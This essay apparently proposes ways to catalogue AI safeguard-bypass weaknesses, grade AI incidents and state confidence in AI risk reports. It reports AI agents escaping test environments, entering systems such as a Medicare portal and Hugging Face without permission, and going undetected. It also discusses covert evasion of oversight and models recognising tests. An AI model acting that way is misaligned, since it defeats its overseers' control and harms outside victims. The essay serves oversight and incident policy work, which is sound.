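CVE already covers ordinary software flaws in AI products, such as those in LangFlow. It is less suited to cataloguing repeatable ways of making a model's safeguards fail. A 2025 opinion piece published by the trade association techUK argues that businesses are wrong to assume the CVE process will work for AI threats. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a reason that seems right: a model is shaped by data instead of a programmer's logic, so its flaws are often harder to identify precisely, even when they are easy to exploit.

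A useful entry would need at least four things:

- the family of failure, in general terms
- the models and versions affected, with the success rate, the number of attempts and the date of the test
- any evidence of real misuse, and how firm it is
- the status of the fix, and who tested it

Each entry has to describe a family of variants, because a single weakness can have endless variants and numbering every wording would make the catalogue unmanageable. Software security already does this with CWE, MITRE's list of types of weakness, which is separate from its list of individual flaws. Categories based on technology go out of date, however. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme designed before the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, would now put most AI incidents under "other". Sorting failures by which safeguard failed, such as the model's own refusals,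 a separate filter or the limits on an agent's access, would probably last longer, and it would also reveal less to attackers.

Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. A catalogue can avoid part of this problem by keeping one entry for the weakness and adding each new sighting to it.

The catalogue could also cover problems other than misuse. Irregular's faulty test environment would make a good entry, because any developer could check its own tests for the same fault.

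### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

Outside researchers find many of these weaknesses but have trouble reporting them. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, wrote that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. They want a disclosure system like the one in cyber security. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs the research organisation FAR.AI, so both know the problem from the researcher's side. Outside researchers can't use the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, which is open only to member companies.

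Britain's NCSC and AISI had taken up the question a year earlier in a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*. They considered bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report ways round a model's safeguards, and disclosure programmes, which accept such reports without paying. According to Professional Security, their advice builds on the NCSC's existing toolkit for software flaws and on AISI's work judging a public contest to attack AI agents.

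The two bodies hoped such programmes would keep safeguards up to date after release and encourage a habit of responsible reporting. They also warned that sorting and managing reports could be expensive, and that developers need good basic security first (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*). The second warning makes sense, because a collection of working bypasses is worth stealing. "Public disclosure" here seems to mean inviting reports from the public. Whether to publish the bypass method afterwards is a separate, harder question.

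### Fixes that only lower the odds

After a vendor patches a software flaw, a tester can usually show that a particular attack no longer works. This is harder to show for AI models because their failures are statistical. If a developer strengthens its safeguards and a tester then tries a known bypass 100 times without success, the true success rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval, using the standard rule of thumb of three divided by the number of attempts). At that rate, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97^50). The developer might well ban the account before then, but the catalogue entry should still give the measured success rate before and after the change instead of calling the weakness "fixed".

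The result also goes out of date quickly. A developer may replace a model or adjust its filters within weeks, and an unrelated change can bring back an old weakness, so someone would have to repeat the tests on each major version. A bypass can also become more serious without changing, because the same failure matters more in a model that can do more harm. CVSS base scores seldom need revising for that reason.

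AI developers can distribute fixes for the models they host more easily than software makers can for their products, because improved safeguards reach every user at once, with no updates for a hospital to install. Distributing fixes for open-weight models is much harder than for software, since nobody can recall the copies and a user who wants the weakness can keep the old version.

The case for publishing details of a weakness is weaker for hosted models than for installed software. Software makers publish flaws largely so that customers will install the fix. Users of a hosted model have nothing to install, so they gain little from the details, while attackers can try the method on other companies' models. A public entry could therefore name the family of weakness, the affected models and the status of the fix, while the method is shared more narrowly under the Traffic Light Protocol. Outsiders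 would then have to trust the developer's account of how serious the weakness was, unless an independent tester with access confirmed it.

### Start with what people have exploited

EPSS would be the hardest to adapt. Its model learns from attempts to exploit many thousands of flaws, and sensors on many networks can observe those attempts. Attempts to misuse a hosted model show up mainly in its developer's logs, and there are too few distinct families to train a forecast on. A severity score is more practical, especially since the Forum has already proposed a scale for jailbreaks, but scorers would have to revise the scores with each new model. Identifiers work once people agree on the families.

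The known-exploited catalogue transfers best to frontier AI. Each entry records that someone has used a weakness, which stays true whatever the success rate is on the latest version of the model. Developers already collect the evidence when they investigate and ban accounts, as Anthropic did with the hackers whose methods it mapped to ATT&CK. The public entry can leave out the method. A short list is also much easier to maintain than a complete one, as NIST has found.

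Because the catalogue would rely on developers' own records, it would miss most misuse of open-weight models and whatever a developer overlooked or did not disclose. It would have to drop CISA's requirement of a clear step for defenders, or it would leave out weaknesses that developers can only reduce, which may be the ones that matter most. It would still need a basic set of names, but these could start with the few families of weaknesses that developers have seen in real misuse and grow from there.

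## Grading severity and counting incidents

A hospital ranks its security flaws before anyone has attacked it, but national agencies also have to rank attacks that have already happened, because they don't have enough staff to help every victim. The agencies' grades are later used to compile the annual figures that ministers and journalists quote, so quirks in the scale can affect news coverage.

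### The British and American scales

In Britain, the NCSC and the police have sorted incidents into six categories since 2018.

| Category | Criteria, shortened | Who leads the response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. National cyber emergency | Sustained disruption of essential services or harm to national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life | Ministers, with the NCSC coordinating across government |
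| 2. Highly significant | Serious impact on central government, essential services, much of the population or the economy | NCSC |
| 3. Significant | Serious impact on a large organisation or local government, or considerable risk to central government or essential services | NCSC |
| 4. Substantial | Serious impact on a medium-sized organisation, or considerable risk to a large one or to local government | NCSC or law enforcement |
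| 5. Moderate | Attack on a small organisation, considerable risk to a medium-sized one, or early signs of activity against a large one or the government | Law enforcement |
| 6. Localised | Attack on an individual, or early signs of activity against a small or medium-sized organisation | Usually local police |

The NCSC calls the top three categories "nationally significant". Most of the criteria concern the victim, so the same intrusion could be Category 4 at a medium-sized firm and Category 3 at a large one. Because the criteria include "considerable risk", analysts can grade an incident higher before it has done any damage.

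CISA's National Cyber Incident Scoring System gives each incident a score from 0 to 100. Staff choose from set answers on eight factors: the effect on the victim's operations, what the intruder has done so far, how deep in the network this happened, who the intruder seems to be, what information the victim lost, how hard recovery will be, how much other sectors depend on the victim, and how bad the incident could become. Each answer is worth a set number of points, and the score is the weighted average across the eight factors.

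The scores fall into bands of rising priority: baseline, low, medium, high, severe and emergency. A medium incident may affect public safety, national security or the economy, a high one probably will, and an emergency is an imminent threat to lives or to infrastructure on a wide scale. The band guides how quickly CISA acts and how many people it commits. Under a 2016 presidential directive, incidents rated high or above count as significant, and federal agencies can form a joint group to coordinate the response.

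In a weighted average, a low score on one factor can hide an alarming score on another. In a simplified example with invented numbers, effect on operations has a weight of 3, depth of access 2 and lost information 1. An intruder who reaches a water plant's control system but changes nothing scores 0, 100 and 20 on these factors, which averages to about 37. An intruder who knocks out the office email for a week scores 60, 20 and 20, which averages to 40. The email failure ranks higher, although most engineers would worry more about the control system. CISA's factor for potential impact helps to correct this but does not remove the problem. An average would likewise understate the severity of an incident in which an AI agent broke out of its test environment but did little damage.

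### What the agencies count

The NCSC's figures start with reports that organisations send in. Its incident team decides which cases need its support, and analysts grade those. The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026) gives the latest figures, and Infosecurity Magazine (2025) and TechRadar's *UK is being hit by more cyberattacks than ever before, NCSC warns* give those for the two earlier years.

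| Year to the end of August | Reports | Incidents supported | Nationally significant | Significant as a share of supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 | 21% |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 | 48% |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 | 24% |

In the latest year, reports rose by 6% while nationally significant incidents fell by 61%. Serious attacks may have become rarer, fewer of their victims may have reported them, or analysts may have graded similar cases differently. The totals don't show which of these happened, or what caused the jump the year before.

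On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, launched the figures showing this fall and warned that an "unprecedented rise" in incidents could follow within months, because AI now finds old flaws on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The table includes none of that rise because the counting year closed on 31 August.

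Counts also change as people repeat them. In a June speech hosted by the think tank RUSI, Horne said that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its "supporting ecosystem" in the year to May 2026, and that it believed about 75% had links to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026). Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) placed the incidents between January and May and attributed all of them to states. The wrong dates raise the rate from about 17 incidents a month to 40. Briefly's *NCSC demands action amid 50% surge in major UK cyberattacks* reported that nationally significant incidents rose 48% in 2025, but they rose 129%, and 48% was their share of supported incidents.

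Readers also can't subtract the infrastructure figure from the annual totals, because the two cover different twelve-month periods. The NCSC rated only 80 incidents of any kind as nationally significant in the year to August, so many of the infrastructure cases were probably in Category 4 or below.

Germany's BSI counts a wider range of things, including software vulnerabilities, ransomware, malicious programs and reports from infrastructure operators. Its report on the year to June 2025 gave an average of 119 new vulnerabilities a day, 24% more than a year earlier. That figure measures how many flaws people find and is a poor guide to how many attacks succeed. The number of operator reports depends on who has to file them. In December 2025 Germany's law implementing NIS2 raised the number of organisations under BSI supervision from about 4,500 to about 29,500, so reports to the BSI will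 probably rise even if attackers' behaviour does not change.

New Zealand's NCSC publishes incident counts by category every quarter. Its *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents* (2026) reported three "highly significant" incidents in the first three months of 2026, the first since the 2021/22 financial year. A top-category count that rises after years at zero is informative, as long as the criteria have not changed.

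### What a count can hide

Suppose an agency receives 100 reports in a year when victims report one incident in five, which means there were 500 incidents. The next year it receives 150 reports, but victims now report two incidents in five, so there were only 375. Reports rose by 50% while incidents fell by 25%, so a headline about a surge in attacks would be wrong. An agency should expect something like this just after it introduces a simpler reporting form or a new legal duty to report.

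Dividing reports by the reporting rate gives the number of incidents, but the agency has to learn the rate from another source. Agencies rarely have the kind of access the FBI had inside the Hive ransomware gang, so they usually survey a random sample of organisations, asking whether they were attacked and whether they reported it. If a survey of 1,000 firms finds 50 victims, of whom ten reported, the estimated rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 31%. At those rates, 100 reports could represent anywhere from about 320 to 1,100 incidents. A survey of this size would be too small to detect most year-to-year changes, and it would miss victims who never noticed the attack.

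Surveys are still a useful check. In the British government's annual survey, the share of businesses that had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months fell from 50% in 2024 to 43% in 2025, while nationally significant incidents more than doubled between the NCSC's 2024 and 2025 reviews. The two trends are compatible because the survey mostly picks up phishing emails at small firms, but a minister who saw only one figure would be misled.

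Agencies can also compare reports from the same group of organisations over time. After the change in Germany, the BSI could publish one series for organisations that already had to report and another for those newly required to do so. The first would be the better guide to whether attacks were increasing.

Graded incidents and ungraded reports also need separate counts. Say an agency receives 1,000 reports, has time to grade 300 and finds 60 serious ones. The next year it receives 2,000, again grades 300 and finds 60. If it publishes only the number of serious incidents, the two years look the same, even though the number of ungraded reports has risen from 700 to 1,700.

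### AI incident databases

Most published counts of AI incidents come from databases that rely heavily on press coverage. The AI Incident Database, which accepts public submissions and includes alleged harm and near harm, held 1,200 incidents based on 5,300 reports in October 2025. The OECD's monitor searches reputable news media, and its definition requires actual harm. AIAAIC includes events that could have caused harm, provided they became public. Sidhu and colleagues point out that databases with different definitions may capture different events, so their totals are not interchangeable. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to all of its entries.

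Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested how much such data can reveal. A rise in reports may mean that each use of a system has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists are paying more attention, and epidemiologists face a similar problem with outbreaks. The researchers sort each type of harm into one of six phases instead of estimating an exact risk: no evidenced occurrence, rare, rapidly expanding, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, or rare and mitigated. Governments can then match their response to the phase, as they did in the pandemic.

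They correct the counts for reporting delays, divide them by a measure of use, adjust for public attention where that matters, and look for changes in the resulting rate. They first tried this method on self-driving cars because California requires companies to report every collision within ten days and to declare the miles their cars drive. Those reports gave them figures close to the true ones to check their results against.

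The database tracked the official record poorly. It held at most four self-driving incidents a month, while the official record held up to 22 collisions, and the correlation between the two series was only 0.12. When the researchers used each source to assign a phase to each month, the phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The database also missed several shifts that were clear in the official record, including one in mid-2023. The paper counts 85 overlapping months between dates that span only 74, but no plausible correction would make the two sources match well.

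The number of incidents was flat, but incidents per million miles driven seemed to fall. The fall was small enough to be chance (p = 0.27), so the data can't show that the cars became safer. Still, the example shows why a count is hard to interpret without a measure of use.

The researchers concluded that experts should decide on the phase, using the statistics as one input. To demonstrate this, they read the database's reports themselves and picked out three turning points, such as the arrival of a second company's cars in California in 2022. Their reading is weaker evidence than the statistical test because they had already analysed the official collision data. A fairer trial would use experts who had never seen that data.

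They also studied 296 deepfake incidents, for which no official record exists. The adjusted data showed a lasting rise from March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. The result held when they varied their assumptions, but it depends on an odd measure of use, the number of people who had bookmarked eight face-swapping and similar projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They connect the rise with the programs Roop and FaceFusion, which were released in 2023, after the rise began. The six-phase rules put the recent period in "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers judged that no intervention had clearly reduced the problem and changed the label to "unmitigated".

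The lesson from California for frontier AI is that mandatory reports and a measure of use are much more valuable than press coverage. Developers already have a measure of use. Anthropic found unauthorised access in six runs, or about four in every 100,000 it reviewed, though that rate applies only to its hacking tests, some of which had a faulty environment.

Victim surveys would work poorly here, since the organisations Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. An auditor could check a random sample of a developer's runs for incidents the developer had missed or not reported. Two such incidents in 10,000 sampled runs would suggest about 200 in a million. If the auditor found none, there could still be up to about 300 in a million, so the samples would have to be large.

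### Grading AI incidents

The US guidance of October 2026 leaves severity scores for control incidents to future work, and Sidhu and colleagues found no standard classification for companies to use when sorting alerts. Existing proposals cover parts of the problem. CSET's harm framework separates tangible from intangible harm, and actual from potential harm. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposed dividing loss of control into "deviation", "bounded" and "strict" by severity and duration.

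Nuclear regulators have handled a similar problem since 1990 with an international seven-level scale. They rate each event by its harm to people and the environment, the state of the barriers inside the plant, and how many layers of safety failed. The highest of the three ratings sets the level. In 2006, two of four backup generators failed to start at Sweden's Forsmark plant after an electrical fault. Regulators graded the event at level 2, although no radiation escaped. But failed safety layers alone cannot take an event above level 3, which reserves the top of the scale for actual releases.

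A simple AI scale could borrow the idea of separate ratings and publish two of them, one for harm and one for control.

| Points | Impact (for the harm grade) | Autonomy (for the control grade) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody outside the developer affected | The agent kept to its instructions |
| 1 | Unauthorised access or brief disruption, without serious damage | A control stopped the agent from doing something uninstructed |
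| 2 | Serious damage, or loss of sensitive material, at one or a few organisations | The agent broke a limit or entered a system without permission |
| 3 | Death, serious injury or disruption of an essential service | The agent broke several limits in turn, or carried on after recognising that it had no permission |
| 4 | Many deaths, or lasting disruption of essential services | The agent kept going after people tried to stop it |
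| Add 1 | If nobody can fully undo the effects (reversibility) | If the operator took more than a day to notice (detection) |

The extra points apply only to events that already score at least 1, so each grade runs from 0 to 5. Detection belongs in the grade because automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

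The Hugging Face breach scores 2 for impact because the agents took private code and working credentials. It gets no extra point for reversibility if OpenAI deleted every copy, but it would get one if a criminal had the copies. Its control grade is 4 because the agents broke several limits and OpenAI took more than a week to discover its own involvement. The Medicare agent's harm grade is 1 because it read non-public files but apparently took no personal data. Its control grade is 3 because it entered the portal without permission and OpenAI took weeks to notice.

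The table below adds the takeover inside OpenAI's own network on 5 July and the likely NCSC category for each event if the victim had been British. The NCSC has not graded any of these events.

| Event | Harm grade | Control grade | Likely NCSC category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 2 | 4 | 4, or 3 if analysts counted the firms that rely on the site |
| Medicare portal | 1 | 3 | 5, or 3 if they saw considerable risk to central government |
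| Takeover inside OpenAI | 0 | At least 2 | Probably none |

The Medicare case could reach Category 3 on the NCSC scale because the victim was a government agency. If the same agent had done the same things to a small shop, the category would drop to 5, but the control grade would still be 3. Letting the grade depend on the victim makes sense for an agency deciding which victims need help, but a monitor studying how agents behave needs a grade that doesn't change with the victim.

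The widest disagreement is over the event on 5 July. It harmed no outsider, so a scale based on damage gives no reason to act on it, but agents from the same series of tests were on the open internet three days later. A control grade of 2 would at least have required a written explanation before the tests restarted. Since a scale designed after an event can be made to flag it, a better test would be to apply the criteria to the summer's other escapes and count how many with the same grade led to no further incident.

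The response should rise with the grade, because a strong response to every control grade of 2 could be wasteful. Developers could include a 1 in their periodic totals and file an ordinary report for a 2. For a 3 or above, they would tell the authority the same day and suspend similar runs until they understood the cause. Events with a harm grade of 3 or more would go to the government's emergency system whatever their control grade. Because the two grades remain separate, the scale needs no cap like the one on the nuclear scale, and a control grade of 4 would not suggest to the public that people had been hurt.

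The point for late detection could discourage developers from searching their records, just as a reporting duty that starts at discovery could, because a developer that never searches would never receive the point. Fines should therefore not depend on the grade.

Graders will also disagree over phrases such as "serious damage", and a developer grading its own agent will be tempted to choose the lower number. Several people should grade the same past incidents independently before anyone relies on the scale, and the authority should be able to change a developer's grade. Some disagreements are about the facts. Until investigators settle whether the Medicare agent forced its way in or used a route open to guests, its control grade should be a range from 2 to 4 rather than a single number.

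## Judging sources and stating confidence

A range of grades shows that the graders are unsure, but readers also need to know why. The facts may be well established but open to interpretation, or the evidence may come from someone with a reason to slant it. Intelligence analysts distinguish these problems by judging three things separately: how good the source and its information are, how likely the conclusion is, and how much confidence the evidence supports. Cyber agencies have adopted this practice, and it is even more important for a monitor that relies on developers' accounts of their own models.

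### Grading the source and the item

British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty code during the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it. Analysts give each report a letter for the source and a number for the information. The labels below come from *Admiralty Scale*, a version that threat-sharing software can read.

| Letter | The source is | Number | The item is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
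| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Impossible to judge | 6 | Impossible to judge |

The letter depends mostly on the source's record, so a first-time source normally gets an F, which isn't a bad mark. The number depends on whether the item fits what analysts already know and whether others confirm it. NATO's instructions, in a copy kept by ETURWG, a working group on representing uncertainty, require raters to consider the two independently. For example, an improbable rumour from a good informant could be rated B5, and a known liar's claim that others confirm could be rated E1.

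Raters find it hard to judge a source and its information separately. A 1968 study found that they mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, which suggests that they let the source's reputation decide the number. Readers also struggle to interpret the codes. In a 1975 experiment, US Army captains saw pairs of camps, each with a coded report of a coming attack, and picked the camp in greater danger. They also gave each code a probability. In about a third of cases, their choices and probabilities conflicted or left the order of the codes unclear. The code is therefore better for recording why someone trusted an item than for measuring how much to trust it.

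### Likelihood and confidence

For the second judgement, British analysts use the probability yardstick, which the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out in full. The American equivalent is Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

| UK term | UK range | US term | US range |
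|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

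The British government prefers words to single figures for stating probability because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and "55%" would look too precise. Its probability yardstick matches each term to an approximate range and leaves gaps between the ranges, so an estimate of 52% has no term. "Unlikely" covers a much wider range on the American scale than on the British one. The UK Government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* says British analysts who use other probability words should explain them. The NCSC uses the yardstick in its forecasts about AI.

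Confidence is a judgement about the evidence behind a likelihood estimate. Under ICD 203, analysts must explain the basis for their confidence, such as the quantity and quality of their sources, and may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Readers can easily misread a phrase like "high confidence that an attack is unlikely" as a single probability.

In a paper written in 2019, though, researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024), which trains US intelligence staff, pointed out that the American directive never defined its confidence levels. Agencies then set different criteria, and analysts seemed to default to "moderate". They also showed that likelihood and confidence are not fully separable, since it makes no sense to call an invasion almost certain while having low confidence in that judgement. The British system is clearer. Analysts choose high,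 moderate or low confidence after assessing the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state what leaves them uncertain and, where appropriate, what would raise their confidence.

### One statement, three judgements

Suppose a hospital finds an intruder in its booking system, and a monitor is assessing the claim that an agent run by Developer A got in. The hospital's security team sends logs showing connections from a cloud address the developer uses. The team has been accurate before, so it gets a B. The logs fit how agents have behaved elsewhere, but nobody has confirmed them, so they get a 2.

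That grade covers only the logs. To assess the statement itself, the analyst has to consider whether a customer of Developer A, or someone using a stolen account, used the same address. The analyst judges the statement likely (55–75%), but has low confidence in that judgement because it rests on one organisation's logs and Developer A hasn't searched its own records.

Two days later Developer A finds the matching session. The logs are now graded B1, the statement is almost certain, and the analyst's confidence is high. All three judgements rose together, which helps explain why people confuse them, but they can also move in opposite directions. If the developer had instead shown that thousands of customers used the address that day, the logs would still be B2, and the statement might drop to unlikely while the analyst's confidence rose because there was more evidence.

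### Multiplying two likelihoods

Assessments often depend on a chain of events. Suppose an analyst thinks it likely (55% to 75%) that agents in a coming test will find a way onto the internet, and highly likely (80% to 90%) that agents who do so will enter somebody's system without permission. The chance of both is the product of the two, which ranges from 0.55 × 0.80 = 0.44 to 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675, or about 44% to 68%.

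No yardstick term covers that range, which starts in "realistic possibility", crosses the gap above it and ends in "likely". An analyst who wrote "likely" because each step was at least likely would overstate the bottom of the range. The mismatch is worse with the American terms, where "likely" followed by "very likely" gives 44% to 76%, a range that begins inside "unlikely".

The multiplication is valid only if the second estimate assumes that the first event has happened. If two analysts estimated the events separately and nobody knows how they are related, the chance of both could be anywhere from 35% to 75%. (The lower limit is 0.55 + 0.80 − 1, and the upper limit is the top of "likely", because two events can't happen together more often than either happens alone.)

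Analysts can avoid most of this by estimating a numerical probability for each step and choosing the word that expresses likelihood only after combining them. For example, estimates of 65% and 85% multiply to about 55%, which analysts can publish alongside the range.

### What readers think the words mean

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office in the 1950s, discovered by accident that his colleagues meant different things by the same phrase. In 1951 his staff wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility", by which Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

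In 2014 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues reported a larger study of the same problem in climate science. More than 10,000 people in 24 countries read sentences from the UN climate panel's reports and gave the probability they thought each one conveyed. Their estimates were closer to 50% than the scientists intended, so "very likely" seemed less likely and "very unlikely" more likely. Printing the probability range next to the term brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

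Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the American intelligence terms in 2019. They divided 924 online participants into four groups. One saw the words alone, one could click to open the full table, one could hover over a word to see its range, and one saw the range in brackets in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". On average, participants' interpretations matched the directive 32% of the time with the words alone and 66% with the brackets. Only the brackets made a substantial difference, so a table at the front of a report is probably not enough.

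These participants were members of the public. Officials who read assessments every week may do better, though Kent's colleagues were professionals and did badly.

The fear of false precision also looks overdone. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to match the coarse categories that analysts' words imply. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, so the forecasters' finer distinctions carried information. Tournament questions have clear answers and deadlines, which many questions about frontier AI lack, so the loss from rounding may be smaller there.

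### How good intelligence forecasts are

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. They also need to discriminate, by giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Somebody who always gives the average rate can be perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts are useless for telling which events are more likely.

The best evidence comes from Canada, where David Mandel, a government defence scientist, and Alan Barnes, a former intelligence official, scored 1,514 forecasts from a strategic intelligence unit and published the results in 2014. Both calibration and discrimination were very good, and senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. The analysts' main fault was hedging more than their record justified, particularly on harder questions and on those that mattered most to policy. Moving the estimates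 mathematically towards 0% or 100% removed much of that error.

These results come from a single unit in Ottawa, which attached numerical probabilities to its judgements and covered the Middle East and Africa, regions with long records to learn from. Nobody has a comparable set of scored forecasts about frontier AI. The unit's good calibration doesn't mean that "unlikely" deserves the same trust when an analyst uses it about AI, especially when the technology changes between one forecast and the next.

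### How AI reports state their conclusions

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the broadest assessment of AI risk, is the work of more than 100 experts. It reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI to inform diplomatic discussions. It describes the technology's overall trajectory as "deeply uncertain", according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). It also states that experts' views vary widely on how likely AI systems are to escape human control, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That is an honest account of the disagreement, but a minister can't tell from it whether most experts put the likelihood between 1% and 5% or between 1% and 60%. The experts could publish the spread of their estimates without having to agree on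 a single likelihood.

AISI mostly publishes measurements. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, for example, put models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks at about half, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. AISI ran the tests itself, so the source is strong. The report largely leaves out how likely someone is to use the ability to do harm, and how confident anyone should be that a test predicts a real attack.

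Developers come closest to giving a verdict, usually in a word or two. Anthropic rates the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with that rating but describes such assessments as "a function of vibes", meaning that the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement call.

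"Low" here merges how likely harm is with how bad it would be, and the word has no place for confidence. The history of the rating shows the strain:

- In 2025 Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).
- A later risk summary from Anthropic put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than" for earlier models.
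- In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its Mythos 5 system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. The summary had given the alignment risk as "low", and the correct rating was "very low".
- In August the company raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

The added phrases in the first two ratings suggest that the scale has too few steps to express what the company meant. Because neither term was tied to a number, readers of the June summary had little chance of spotting the mistake.

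The August report gives no separate confidence rating. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the 186-page document, notes that the company kept its rating of the risk from automated AI research at "low" but held it with less conviction, partly because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. A separate confidence rating would have shown that drop to anyone comparing the report with the previous one.

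METR (2026) makes a different mistake in its summary for Mythos 5.2, where it writes "We are uncertain, but think it's unlikely" that the model can fully automate AI research and development. ICD 203 forbids putting confidence and likelihood in the same sentence. The British yardstick defines "unlikely" as 25–35%, which is an alarming probability for such a capability and may be far higher than METR meant.

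| Statement | Source | Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Published research | Missing; reports that opinions vary | General uncertainty, no level |
| AISI's test results | Its own tests | Missing for real-world harm | Missing for real-world harm |
| Anthropic's "low" | The developer itself | Merged with severity | No separate rating |
| METR on Mythos 5.2 | Described openly | A word without a range | Merged with likelihood |

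### A long chain of words

Anthropic's August rating rests on a longer chain than the two-step example above. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, explains that the company sorts misalignment into kinds and treats the risk from each as a product of three terms. Judging by the claims Anthropic defends, the terms are roughly how likely that kind of misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely the company is to miss it or fail to stop it.

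Most of the terms are verbal rather than numerical. In the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and claims that it is "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from it. The second phrase is on neither government's scale. If "very unlikely" meant 5–20%, as on the US scale, and "somewhat likely" meant 55–80%, there would be a 1% to 9% chance that a model was misaligned in this way and that the company would fail to contain any harm it attempted. A 9% chance would be high for a catastrophe. Anthropic may have had much smaller numbers in mind, or may consider the harm itself improbable, but readers have to guess.

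Many of the claims also depend on the first, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade oversight. If that claim is wrong, the absence of observed misbehaviour proves little and several claims fail at once. Multiplying the claims' probabilities of failure as if they were independent would understate the risk.

A numerical range would make such disagreements easier to settle. METR estimated in November that AI had sped up research and development at Anthropic about 1.9 times, and perhaps as much as three times, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic's threshold for this risk, as quoted in the discussion under the LessWrong post, is double the pace before AI assistance. If the two measures are comparable, METR's central estimate is just under the threshold and its upper estimate is far over it. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision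 that Mythos 5.2 doesn't cross the threshold. Given such a wide range, Anthropic should at least state how likely it is that the threshold has not been crossed.

### Grading a developer, an evaluator and a victim

The Admiralty code works on AI reports if the monitor applies it to each item instead of each document.

A developer reporting on its own model has the best access and the strongest interest in the result. A company with a mixed record would get a C, and one that has never reported before would get an F. The number should depend on whether the claim favours the company. An admission that an agent entered someone's system goes against the company's interest, so a 2 is reasonable. "We found no evidence that it took data" favours the company and depends on how hard the company looked, so it should start at 3. Alignment results need similar caution because models often recognise tests.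 Anthropic scored 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts as showing a choice shaped by awareness of being tested (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can question staff and read records, as the METR and Redwood researchers did during their six days at OpenAI. A grade of B for reliability would be fair for an organisation with a good record. The number for credibility depends on what the evaluator saw. A finding from raw logs that the evaluator chose itself could get a 2. An employee's statement in an interview should keep the developer's grade, because the evaluator is only passing it on.

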